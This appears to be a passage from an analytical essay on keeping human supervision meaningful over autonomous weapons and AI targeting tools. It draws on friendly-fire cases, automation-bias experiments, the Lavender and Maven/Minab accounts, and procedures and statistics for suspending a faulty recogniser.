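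The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, which took up much of the captain's attention. An operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport the airliner had departed from, and it probably picked up a military aircraft's signal there. Crew members then reported that the airliner was descending towards them. It was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, and the crew had misread the Aegis data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The airliner was 9 miles away when the ship fired two missiles.

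The mistake persisted after the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the first official account with the inquiry's findings. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had said that the aircraft was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor.

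More time might have helped, but the correct altitude was available on the ship. The crew needed someone to compare the spoken reports with the numbers on the screen. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Better displays address the misreading more directly than testing, since even a calm operator can misread a number that is hard to find.

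### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March 2003, and both crew members died. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

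The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the wider airspace. The crew's training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But waiting is easier to recommend in hindsight, because a real missile would have been heading for the crew.

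On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and defence analyst, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit's launchers were on standby when it was ordered to ready them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, the crew had almost no time to stop the attack, because nobody had to approve the shot and people did not realise that readying the launchers would start the attack.

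In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit the conditions. Coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks. Even if the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

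### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, according to a timeline from the Navy's investigation in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). It also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

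The Navy's chain of command worked much like the supervision of an autonomous weapon. Kevin Eyer, a retired cruiser captain, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay written before the investigation came out, that the strike group's commander watches the battle and can overrule any subordinate. If the commander and the officers acting for them do nothing, the engagement goes ahead.

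In this incident, the first warning reached the strike group's staff around the time of the shots. The staff's military lawyer noticed that the supposed missile now carried the blue symbol for a friendly aircraft. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the staff's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, and by then the second missile had long since missed.

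What misled the cruiser's crew had accumulated over hours and weeks:

- Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. and had been unreliable for weeks.
- The identification equipment was faulty, and according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch did not know it.
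- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead had problems of its own.
- The watch was changing over as the jets came back, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes.

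The jets therefore appeared as unknown contacts in an area where Houthi forces had just been launching drones and missiles. The investigation nevertheless found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that investigators criticised people at several levels for relying too much on the ship's technology and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

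For the first jet, this judgement seems fair, because the evidence that it was friendly had been available before launch. The second jet is harder to judge, because the staff had at most about a minute between the two launches to connect a blue symbol and a radio call with what the cruiser was about to do. That is longer than the 34 seconds in the example, but it helps only if somebody understands the warning at once and can reach the crew. The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Eyer believes that operators on the cruiser had correctly identified the jet, and that one of them reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking up. His account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the Navy's finding, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), that the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", meaning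 people who step in firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

It remains unclear whether anyone tried to abort the second missile in flight. Days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was examining whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance. A year later, The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the missile had "deactivated before impact", but not how, or whether a person had done it. The jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. This doesn't show whether someone aborted it, because such missiles normally coast after their fuel runs out, and the pilot had also turned on the afterburners to escape. The Navy has published the investigation only with heavy redactions. The near miss therefore doesn't prove that a supervisor can save an aircraft after a missile has been launched at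 it.

A ship's combat system can abort some interceptors in flight. In a June 2017 test, a sailor mistakenly labelled the target as friendly, and the SM-3 interceptor destroyed itself, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017). Gettysburg had fired a different type, the SM-2. An easy abort also carries a risk, since in combat the same mistake would have let a real missile through.

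### When there is too little time

Planners can save time by making some decisions before launch. In the example, deciding took 9 of the supervisor's 34 seconds. If the commander has already ordered a stop whenever three people come within 200 metres, deciding might take only 2 seconds. The total would then be 27 seconds, one less than the 28 available, so a supervisor who is 2 seconds slower than expected would still be too late.

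A monitor on board the missile can stop the attack automatically, without a radio link. If it reacts in half a second, it can respond to a bus that appears at any time in the first 31.5 seconds of the flight, compared with the first 8 seconds for the supervisor who needs 20 seconds. Automatic stops are a good backup for the supervisor but not a replacement, because the monitor's sensors may not recognise the danger and a false alarm may waste the missile.

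Delaying an engagement helps most before firing, when a 30-second pause gives a supervisor nearly 30 useful seconds. A longer flight also gives the supervisor more time, but it gives civilians more time to arrive. With loitering munitions, it makes sense to pause before the dive, while the drone can still circle. When a ship is under attack, a pause after the first shot might save a friendly jet, but it might also let a missile through, so the crew needs a quick way to check whether anyone has reported a mistake.

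Requiring a person to fire each shot does not prevent misidentification either. In March 2026, three US F-15s went down over Kuwait, and CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that the suspect was a piloted fighter jet. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that another US aircraft brought down an American F-16 there on 4 December 2026 through what the military calls "incorrect targeting". The causes are not yet public, so neither case shows whether more time would have helped.

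Repairs and training can also save time, because a crew that trusts faulty equipment uses its limited time on the wrong question. After the Gettysburg shooting, the Navy spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an identification problem that also affected other ships, and started 15 training initiatives. It would be cheaper to tell each new watch which equipment has failed and to forbid automatic engagement until someone has found another way to identify friendly aircraft.

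If none of these measures gives the supervisor enough time, the commander cannot count the supervisor as a safeguard. That doesn't automatically make the attack unlawful, but the commander then has to rely on limits on where and when the weapon is used and what it can target. Those limits will often be too weak where civilians may be present, so the commander should choose a slower mode or another weapon there.

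A weapon can leave its supervisor more time than another and still be more dangerous to civilians. A long-range missile crew may have minutes to decide, but the missile can hit an airliner at 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres), beyond the reach of a close-in gun with a range of 1,500 metres. Before switching on the gun's automatic mode, its crew mainly has to make sure that no helicopters, low-flying aircraft or boats are nearby, whereas the missile's crew has to know about every civilian flight for many miles around before using it.

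## Keeping the human veto real

A supervisor with plenty of time may still let a wrong strike go ahead. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to fail to notice and act on a problem the machine does not flag (an error of omission). A Patriot crew made an error of commission in 2003 when it believed the system's wrong label for a British jet.

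People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a system that is more reliable than they are. This can kill civilians too, for instance if a crew overrules software that has correctly recognised an ambulance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) counts the Vincennes shooting as a case of aversion because the ship's combat system had the right information. But in the official inquiry's account, the crew misread that information, which sounds more like confusion than distrust.

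### Signs in the records

Suppose a targeting program proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and three reviewers each go through the whole list.

| Reviewer | Targets approved | Wrong targets stopped | Lawful targets rejected | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | 99.5% | 4 of 50 | 1 | 80% |
| Careful | 94% | 40 of 50 | 20 | 67% |
| Distrustful | 70% | 45 of 50 | 255 | 15% |

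The rubber-stamping reviewer scores best in the last column because someone who rejects only glaring errors is usually right to reject them. The approval rate can also mislead, since a reviewer who rejected 60 targets at random would approve 94%, the same as the careful reviewer, but would stop only about three of the wrong targets.

An armed force therefore has to check approvals as well as rejections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among known remedies for rubber-stamping, along with requiring reviewers to write down a reason when they agree with the machine as well as when they disagree. In a random sample of 100 approvals from each reviewer, an auditor would expect to find four or five wrong targets from the rubber-stamping reviewer and one from the careful reviewer. The auditor has to examine each target again from scratch, because a wrong strike may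 take months to come to light and nobody finds out much about a target that was never hit.

Review times are harder to interpret. An average of 20 seconds may be enough if most targets are obvious. It is more worrying if a reviewer spends 20 seconds on both a missile launcher in a desert and a house in a town.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to each identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds per picture. After most answers, participants received a recommendation said to come from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They switched 23% of the time. When the advice was attributed to an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25% and those with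 the most 16%. A moderate background seems to make people most willing to defer. But these rates include people who switched to a correct answer, so they don't measure automation bias directly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of the trials analysed and the cadets in 3.9%. These figures are low partly because many of the trials involved correct advice. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates rose to about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials, so the cadets were no better than the public at accepting it.

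This is encouraging but limited evidence about soldiers. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets answered an online questionnaire rather than approving strikes. The design also could not measure errors of omission, which matter most to a supervisor waiting for an alarm.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which people often deferred to a robot's random advice. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

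One likely reason for the difference is that the cadets in the trials analysed could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory. Holbrook's participants who deferred to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer. A supervisor who can recheck a clear picture is probably much better placed than one who has only been warned to be sceptical.

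Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

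Advice from language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who got sound advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. These scores average all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was presumably larger.

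### Measures that helped

All the physicians in that trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Such training clearly doesn't make people immune. It may still help, but the trial couldn't show whether it does because it had no untrained group for comparison. The West Point result suggests that military education helps, but the academy also selects its students, and the cadets had scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public.

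Showing uncertainty has somewhat better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. Half saw ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. A general statement about reliability may help little by itself. The cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in that experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

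Another approach makes reviewers think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by giving their own answer first. Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people and found that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy mental effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the designs also made people rely less on correct advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three measures of this type failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Holbrook's participants had also answered before the robot did, and most still deferred to it. Judging first therefore seems worthwhile mainly when reviewers have their own evidence to judge from.

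Planted errors address a different problem, people's tendency to overlook things they rarely see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the pictures showed one. The researchers then ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled pictures showed cancerous cells. Workers who got feedback on a separate set of pictures, half of which showed cancerous cells, missed fewer than workers whose feedback set had the same 20% share.

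Airports already do something similar. Their X-ray machines insert fake weapons into images of passengers' bags, and screeners learn at once whether they caught one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

A targeting staff could likewise add known schools and clinics to the list of proposed targets to test whether reviewers reject them. It would have to do this at the planning stage, with a lock that keeps the test targets from ever reaching a launch crew. Too many test targets would make reviewers reject more lawful targets, so auditors should track both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections.

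### Who watches, who stops and who takes over

In the battalion's control post, one person should watch the system and another the scene. The first follows the drone's position, its link, the monitor's alarms and the age of the data. The second looks at the target and the road, preferably before seeing the recogniser's label. If one person does both jobs, a flickering alarm can distract them from the bus turning into the road. The scene also contains things the software was not designed to assess. Wood and Rebera point out that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy fighters and still miss facts that affect whether anyone should attack them.

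Both watchers should be able to pause a strike without asking permission, but a written rule won't be enough if the last person who stopped a lawful strike was reprimanded. Commanders should not punish mistaken stops made in good faith. They do have to count them, and can look for patterns, because *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, holds that good oversight also reduces the risks that human intervention creates.

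A stop order could reach the drone like this:

1. Anyone on the radio net says an agreed word and the drone's number.
2. The operator presses pause before asking why.
3. The drone reports that its weapon is locked, and the operator reads the report aloud.
4. If no report arrives within three seconds, the operator sends the command again over a second channel.
5. The commander hears the reason and decides whether to resume or cancel.

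Crews should practise the spoken veto and time it, because any delay between the order and the weapon locking leaves the supervisor less time to decide.

A warning has further to travel when a headquarters uses a decision-support system and another unit fires the weapon. The analyst who discovers a mistake may not know which crew has the target or whether it has already fired. The target list should therefore show, for each approved target, which crew has it, how to reach that crew directly, and the latest time the attack can be aborted. Without this information, a warning can fail to reach the crew in time, as happened at Kunduz.

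Shift changes need some overlap, say ten minutes in which both supervisors watch and the drones hold their fire. The outgoing supervisor should hand over a short list:

- the strikes that are still approved, with the date of the evidence for each
- equipment that is faulty or switched off
- doubts that nobody has resolved
- alarms that the outgoing supervisor has decided to ignore, and why

The new supervisor should then confirm or suspend each open approval in their own name. A supervisor who confirms an attack has decided on it, so the duty to verify clearly applies to them too.

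Finally, a commander has to limit how many decisions each person makes. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. If the battalion receives 200 recommendations in an hour and has two reviewers, each reviewer has 36 seconds per target, no matter how good the screen and the training are.

### A second reviewer

More reviewers help only if they don't all make the same mistakes, and the way they combine their judgements matters too. If each of three independent reviewers recognises a wrong target with probability p, a majority of them will recognise it with probability

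p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers judge independently and each catches less than half of wrong targets, their majority vote catches fewer than a single reviewer would. For example, if each reviewer catches 40%, the majority catches only 35%. Epping and colleagues found this effect in the blood-cell experiment when cancerous cells were rarest. In that condition, the majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did.

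Any one of the three reviewers could be allowed to stop the strike, instead of requiring a majority. They would then catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the wrong targets, but they would also stop more lawful attacks. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of lawful targets, the three together reject about 14%.

In practice, reviewers will not be fully independent. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) warns that a flawed AI can lead several operators into the same error at once. Each reviewer may also look less carefully because the other is there. A second reviewer adds little by reading the same file with a colleague's signature on it, and much more by working from fresh imagery without seeing the recommendation or the first verdict.

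This extra check is usually easy to justify when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. When only 28 seconds are available, two people do not have time to confer, so a second person is useful only if they have a separate stop button.

### Israel's Lavender

When a decision-support system proposes targets, the human decision can become a formality if the list is long and the reviewer has nothing to check it against.

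In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that the Lavender program had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to their report, a check of a sample had found the program wrong about 10% of the time, yet early in the war officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man.

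If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Most of them were presumably also men, so the check would have caught few of these mistakes. To catch the rest, reviewers would have needed time to examine the evidence linking each person to an armed group.

The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal requirements. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

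That would place the problem in the rules rather than in the reviewer. If the rules accept a weak match, even a diligent reviewer will approve misidentified people as targets because they meet the standard. Kahn and colleagues themselves note that an organisation's procedures can lead staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they treat this as a failure of the organisation, not a bias in the operator. The army's records of approval rates and review times would help show which account is right.

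### Maven and the school in Minab

The US Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data for planning and targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. This saves time, but it removes one point where a lawyer would have had to think the case through.

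On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by September, but officials involved in it described the findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

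The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as military, and staff entered the site into Maven with that label. Work on target lists had once taken hours but now took minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information, although it is unclear why.

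The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target is optional, and that it is unclear whether anyone used it.

How much AI contributed to the Minab school strike is disputed. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes former officials who blame the people who compiled the target lists. They think AI might have prevented the strike, since comparing old and new images or doing a simple web search would have revealed the school. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian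 Express, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans keep the final authority over what to attack.

These accounts are largely compatible. People created the wrong label before Maven existed, and nothing published so far shows that software chose the school by itself. But if staff assumed the data were current because Maven showed no warning, they made an error of omission. Cooper's reply doesn't address that, because a person can make the final decision and still have no reason to doubt what is on the screen.

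The number of targets made such an error more likely. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Albergotti describes a final human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. One person working through 1,000 targets in 48 hours without sleep would have less than three minutes for each, while ten people would have almost half an hour.

The age of the data matters just as much. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If 1 in 200 military sites passed into civilian use each year, about 34 of 1,000 listed sites would have changed after seven years, compared with fewer than one after a month.

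The Los Angeles Times reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The findings are not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on them, and a senior official said the United States does not target civilians.

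The finding on verification seems well founded. The school had a website, and commercial satellite images and the government's own files contained evidence of its use. The site had been on file for years, and the attacker chose when to begin. The US could argue that it had to strike fast to stop Iran from responding, but that may explain only the pace on the day.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. They have reportedly caught some anomalies already. This is a useful second check, provided that staff know what it can't detect and don't assume the intelligence is sound because nothing was flagged.

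### When a recommendation is withdrawn after approval

Suppose a commander approves a strike on a house at 8.00 because a program has linked a phone there to the leader of a rocket unit. At 8.30 a crew launches a missile that will arrive at 9.10 and can be diverted until 9.05. At 8.40 new records show that the phone changed hands last month, and the program withdraws its recommendation.

The withdrawal removes the reason for the approval, but it doesn't prove that the house is civilian, since the rocket unit may still use it. The presumption of civilian use applies directly to a house. The commander has 25 minutes to look for other evidence. If the commander finds none, the crew should divert the missile before 9.05.

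The program should give the reason for a withdrawal as well as the new score, because the right response depends on the reason. If the program moved the house down the list only because a more valuable target had appeared, the strike is as lawful as before. If its confidence fell from 91% to 89% and the cut-off is 90%, somebody should find out what changed, but the commander may well have enough other evidence to continue.

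When the system withdraws a target, it also has to notify the commander and the crew that can abort, because removing the target from a list at headquarters doesn't by itself stop a missile. The system should record which evidence each approval rests on and alert the commander and crew when any of that evidence changes. Approvals also need an expiry time, since some evidence goes out of date without anyone noticing. The staff might require an image from the past week for a fixed building, but even an hour-old location for a phone may be too old.

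In Minab, the correction existed almost seven years before the launch but never reached anyone who could act on it. As at Kunduz, a crew that did not know about the protected building may not have breached the duty to cancel. The state is in a weaker position because one of its analysts had recorded the information.

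## Withdrawing a faulty system and returning it to service

One of the battalion's drones destroys a tractor in fresh snow after its recogniser classified the tractor as a tank with a score of 96%. The supervisor saw the mistake too late to stop the attack. Nineteen other battalions fly drones with the same version of the recogniser, and two of them are also in snow.

### Why one failure concerns every user

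Commanders who activate an autonomous weapon rely mostly on what other people have established about it. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no single person can know everything, so users may assume that others tested the weapon properly and wrote an accurate manual. Once commanders hear about the tractor, they can no longer assume that the test results hold in snow.

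The need to withdraw a weapon from service comes from the rules that apply to each later attack. Article 57 does not mention withdrawal. The ICRC's view is that users must know what else could trigger a strike. On that view, a commander in snow may have to keep the drones away from farms until someone has measured the risk. A commander in a desert without tractors may still be able to use the drones lawfully.

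Some drones may already be circling when the warning arrives. Their supervisors should treat the warning like an alarm from a runtime monitor and pause any strike they can still check.

### From the first report to renewed use

An armed force could respond to the tractor strike in nine steps:

1. **Preserve the logs.** The crew copies the data from the drone and the control post before anyone updates or reuses the equipment.
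2. **Report.** The crew tells one central office which version it used, where, in what weather, and what the drone hit.
3. **Warn.** The office alerts every unit that has this version, even though nobody knows the cause yet.
4. **Restrict or suspend.** Commanders require human approval for each strike, or stop using the drones.
5. **Find the cause.** Engineers run the recorded pictures through the same version and check the camera, the settings and signs of tampering.
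6. **Correct.** They retrain the recogniser, repair the part or rewrite the instructions.
7. **Retest.** Testers try the new version in snow and in all the old conditions, since retraining can introduce new errors.
8. **Repeat the legal review** if the correction changes how the weapon selects or engages targets.
9. **Resume with limits.** A few units use the new version first, with a person approving each strike.

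The warning has to go out early because finding the cause may take weeks. Some warnings will turn out to be unnecessary, but a commander can lift the resulting restriction later, and waiting risks a strike that cannot be undone.

A single failure over snow doesn't show that snow caused it. The recogniser may have trouble with that model of tractor in any weather, so forbidding the drones only over snow might not prevent another error. Until engineers have reproduced the error, requiring human approval for every strike is safer than guessing which conditions are dangerous, and it keeps the drones in use.

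Suspension can also endanger civilians. If the battalions replace the drones with unguided mortars, they may hit more farms than they would have with the faulty recogniser. Commanders should therefore compare the drones with the weapons that would replace them.

The force should decide in advance what triggers a suspension, because officers who need the drones the next day are badly placed to judge how many errors are acceptable. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends this for civilian AI, where auditors should state what to monitor, how often, and what change leads to a reassessment. *Principles into Practice*, a discussion tool produced with Britain's defence research laboratory, also treats acting on reports of malfunctions as part of monitoring.

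Civilian regulators can demand such reports. According to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring after deployment and reports of serious incidents for high-risk systems. But the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it gives no outside regulator the right to a report on the tractor incident.

### What the logs must show

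Investigators need to reconstruct both what the machine did and what the people knew.

| Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the sensors pick up? | The original pictures and readings, with time and position |
| What did the software make of it? | Labels, scores, alarms and commands to the weapon |
| Which system was it? | Model version, settings, mode, recent updates and who approved them |
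| What did the people see and hear? | Recordings of the screen and radio, including the age of the data shown |
| What did they already know? | Their training, the manual in force and the warnings they had opened |
| What did they do? | Each approval, pause and abort, with the time the weapon confirmed it |

Most of the technical items appear in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which also recommends storing logs so that any unauthorised change can be detected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that suppliers may patch or retrain a model after deployment, so the records have to show which version was in use on the day and what had changed. These recommendations concern civilian AI. The items about people matter more in war, because criminal responsibility depends heavily on what the user knew.

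The original picture is the most valuable record for investigating an opaque recogniser. With it and an exact copy of the software, engineers can reproduce the mistake, then digitally remove the snow and check whether the label changes. They can't do either with only the 96% score.

A memory card can hold two hours of pictures, but a single-use munition destroys its card when it explodes. The only pictures left may be the few it sent over a slow link, so the control post should save them. A munition without a link, like those that struck Zaporizhzhia, leaves almost no record unless it fails to explode.

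Even good logs may be unavailable to outside investigators. Bo and colleagues note that these investigators depend on the state's willingness to share evidence, unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. They also argue that a weapon that prevented a state from tracing unlawful conduct would probably be incompatible with the law of armed conflict. States nevertheless dropped the reference to traceability from the text they agreed in September 2026.

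### How many failures are too many

If uses are independent, a weapon that has not failed in n uses could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. For example, after 300 uses without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

Suppose reviewers approved the recogniser on the basis that it wrongly triggers a strike in 0.5% of uses. A faulty update might have raised this to 2%. In 100 uses, the chances are:

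| Failures in 100 uses | If the rate is still 0.5% | If it has risen to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 9% | 60% |
| Three or more | 1.4% | 32% |

If a force waits for statistically significant evidence before withdrawing a weapon, it could keep using a faulty one, and each further failure could kill a farmer. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. After two failures, the force would have to wait for a third to meet that standard. Even if the failure rate really has quadrupled, there is a 68% chance that the third failure won't come within 100 uses.

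It is better to ask how likely it is that something is wrong. If engineers thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that the update had raised the failure rate to 2%, exactly two failures in 100 uses would increase that chance to about 29%. Another 100 uses would then cause, on average, about 0.4 more wrong strikes than they would with a sound recogniser. That may well justify a restriction, particularly if human approval takes only a few minutes per strike.

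Acting on so little evidence also produces false alarms. If all twenty battalions use the drones 100 times and each suspends them after two failures, there is an 85% chance that at least one will suspend them even if the recogniser is no worse than expected. Two failures should therefore lead to a local restriction and a check of all the battalions' figures. Across all 2,000 uses, a sound recogniser would fail about ten times. It would have only about a 0.3% chance of failing twenty or more times, while a recogniser with a 2% failure rate would almost certainly fail that often.

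However, combining all the figures can hide a local fault. If the recogniser fails in 5% of 200 uses in snow and 0.5% of 1,800 uses elsewhere, there will be about 19 failures in total, which looks only somewhat high. Counting snow separately shows about ten failures where the force expected one. The central office therefore needs the number of uses and failures in each condition. It also has to allow for mistakes that nobody discovers. If crews discover only half of their wrong strikes, the true rate is twice the recorded one.

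Some failures justify suspending a system without statistics on how often they occur. If a drone leaves its permitted area and keeps searching for targets, and the approval assumed that this could not happen, one such flight is reason enough to suspend the others.

After the correction, 600 tests without an error would support an error rate of no more than 0.5%, but even a recogniser with half that rate would pass only 22% of the time. Testers could instead plan from the start for about 950 tests with at most one error, or 1,260 with at most two. They must not repeat the 600 tests until one round has no errors, because a recogniser with a true error rate of 0.5% would then have a 40% chance of passing within ten rounds.

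### National and allied policies

The law requires states to take precautions in each attack, investigate suspected war crimes, and suppress other violations. As Bo and colleagues explain, the law doesn't specify how states must investigate. Most of the detail on monitoring and deactivation comes from policy.

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI is the broadest such policy. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces it with a commentary, and Steene helped develop the declaration. Under the declaration, states "should" have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond "by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. If a system keeps learning, they should also make sure, for example through monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded.

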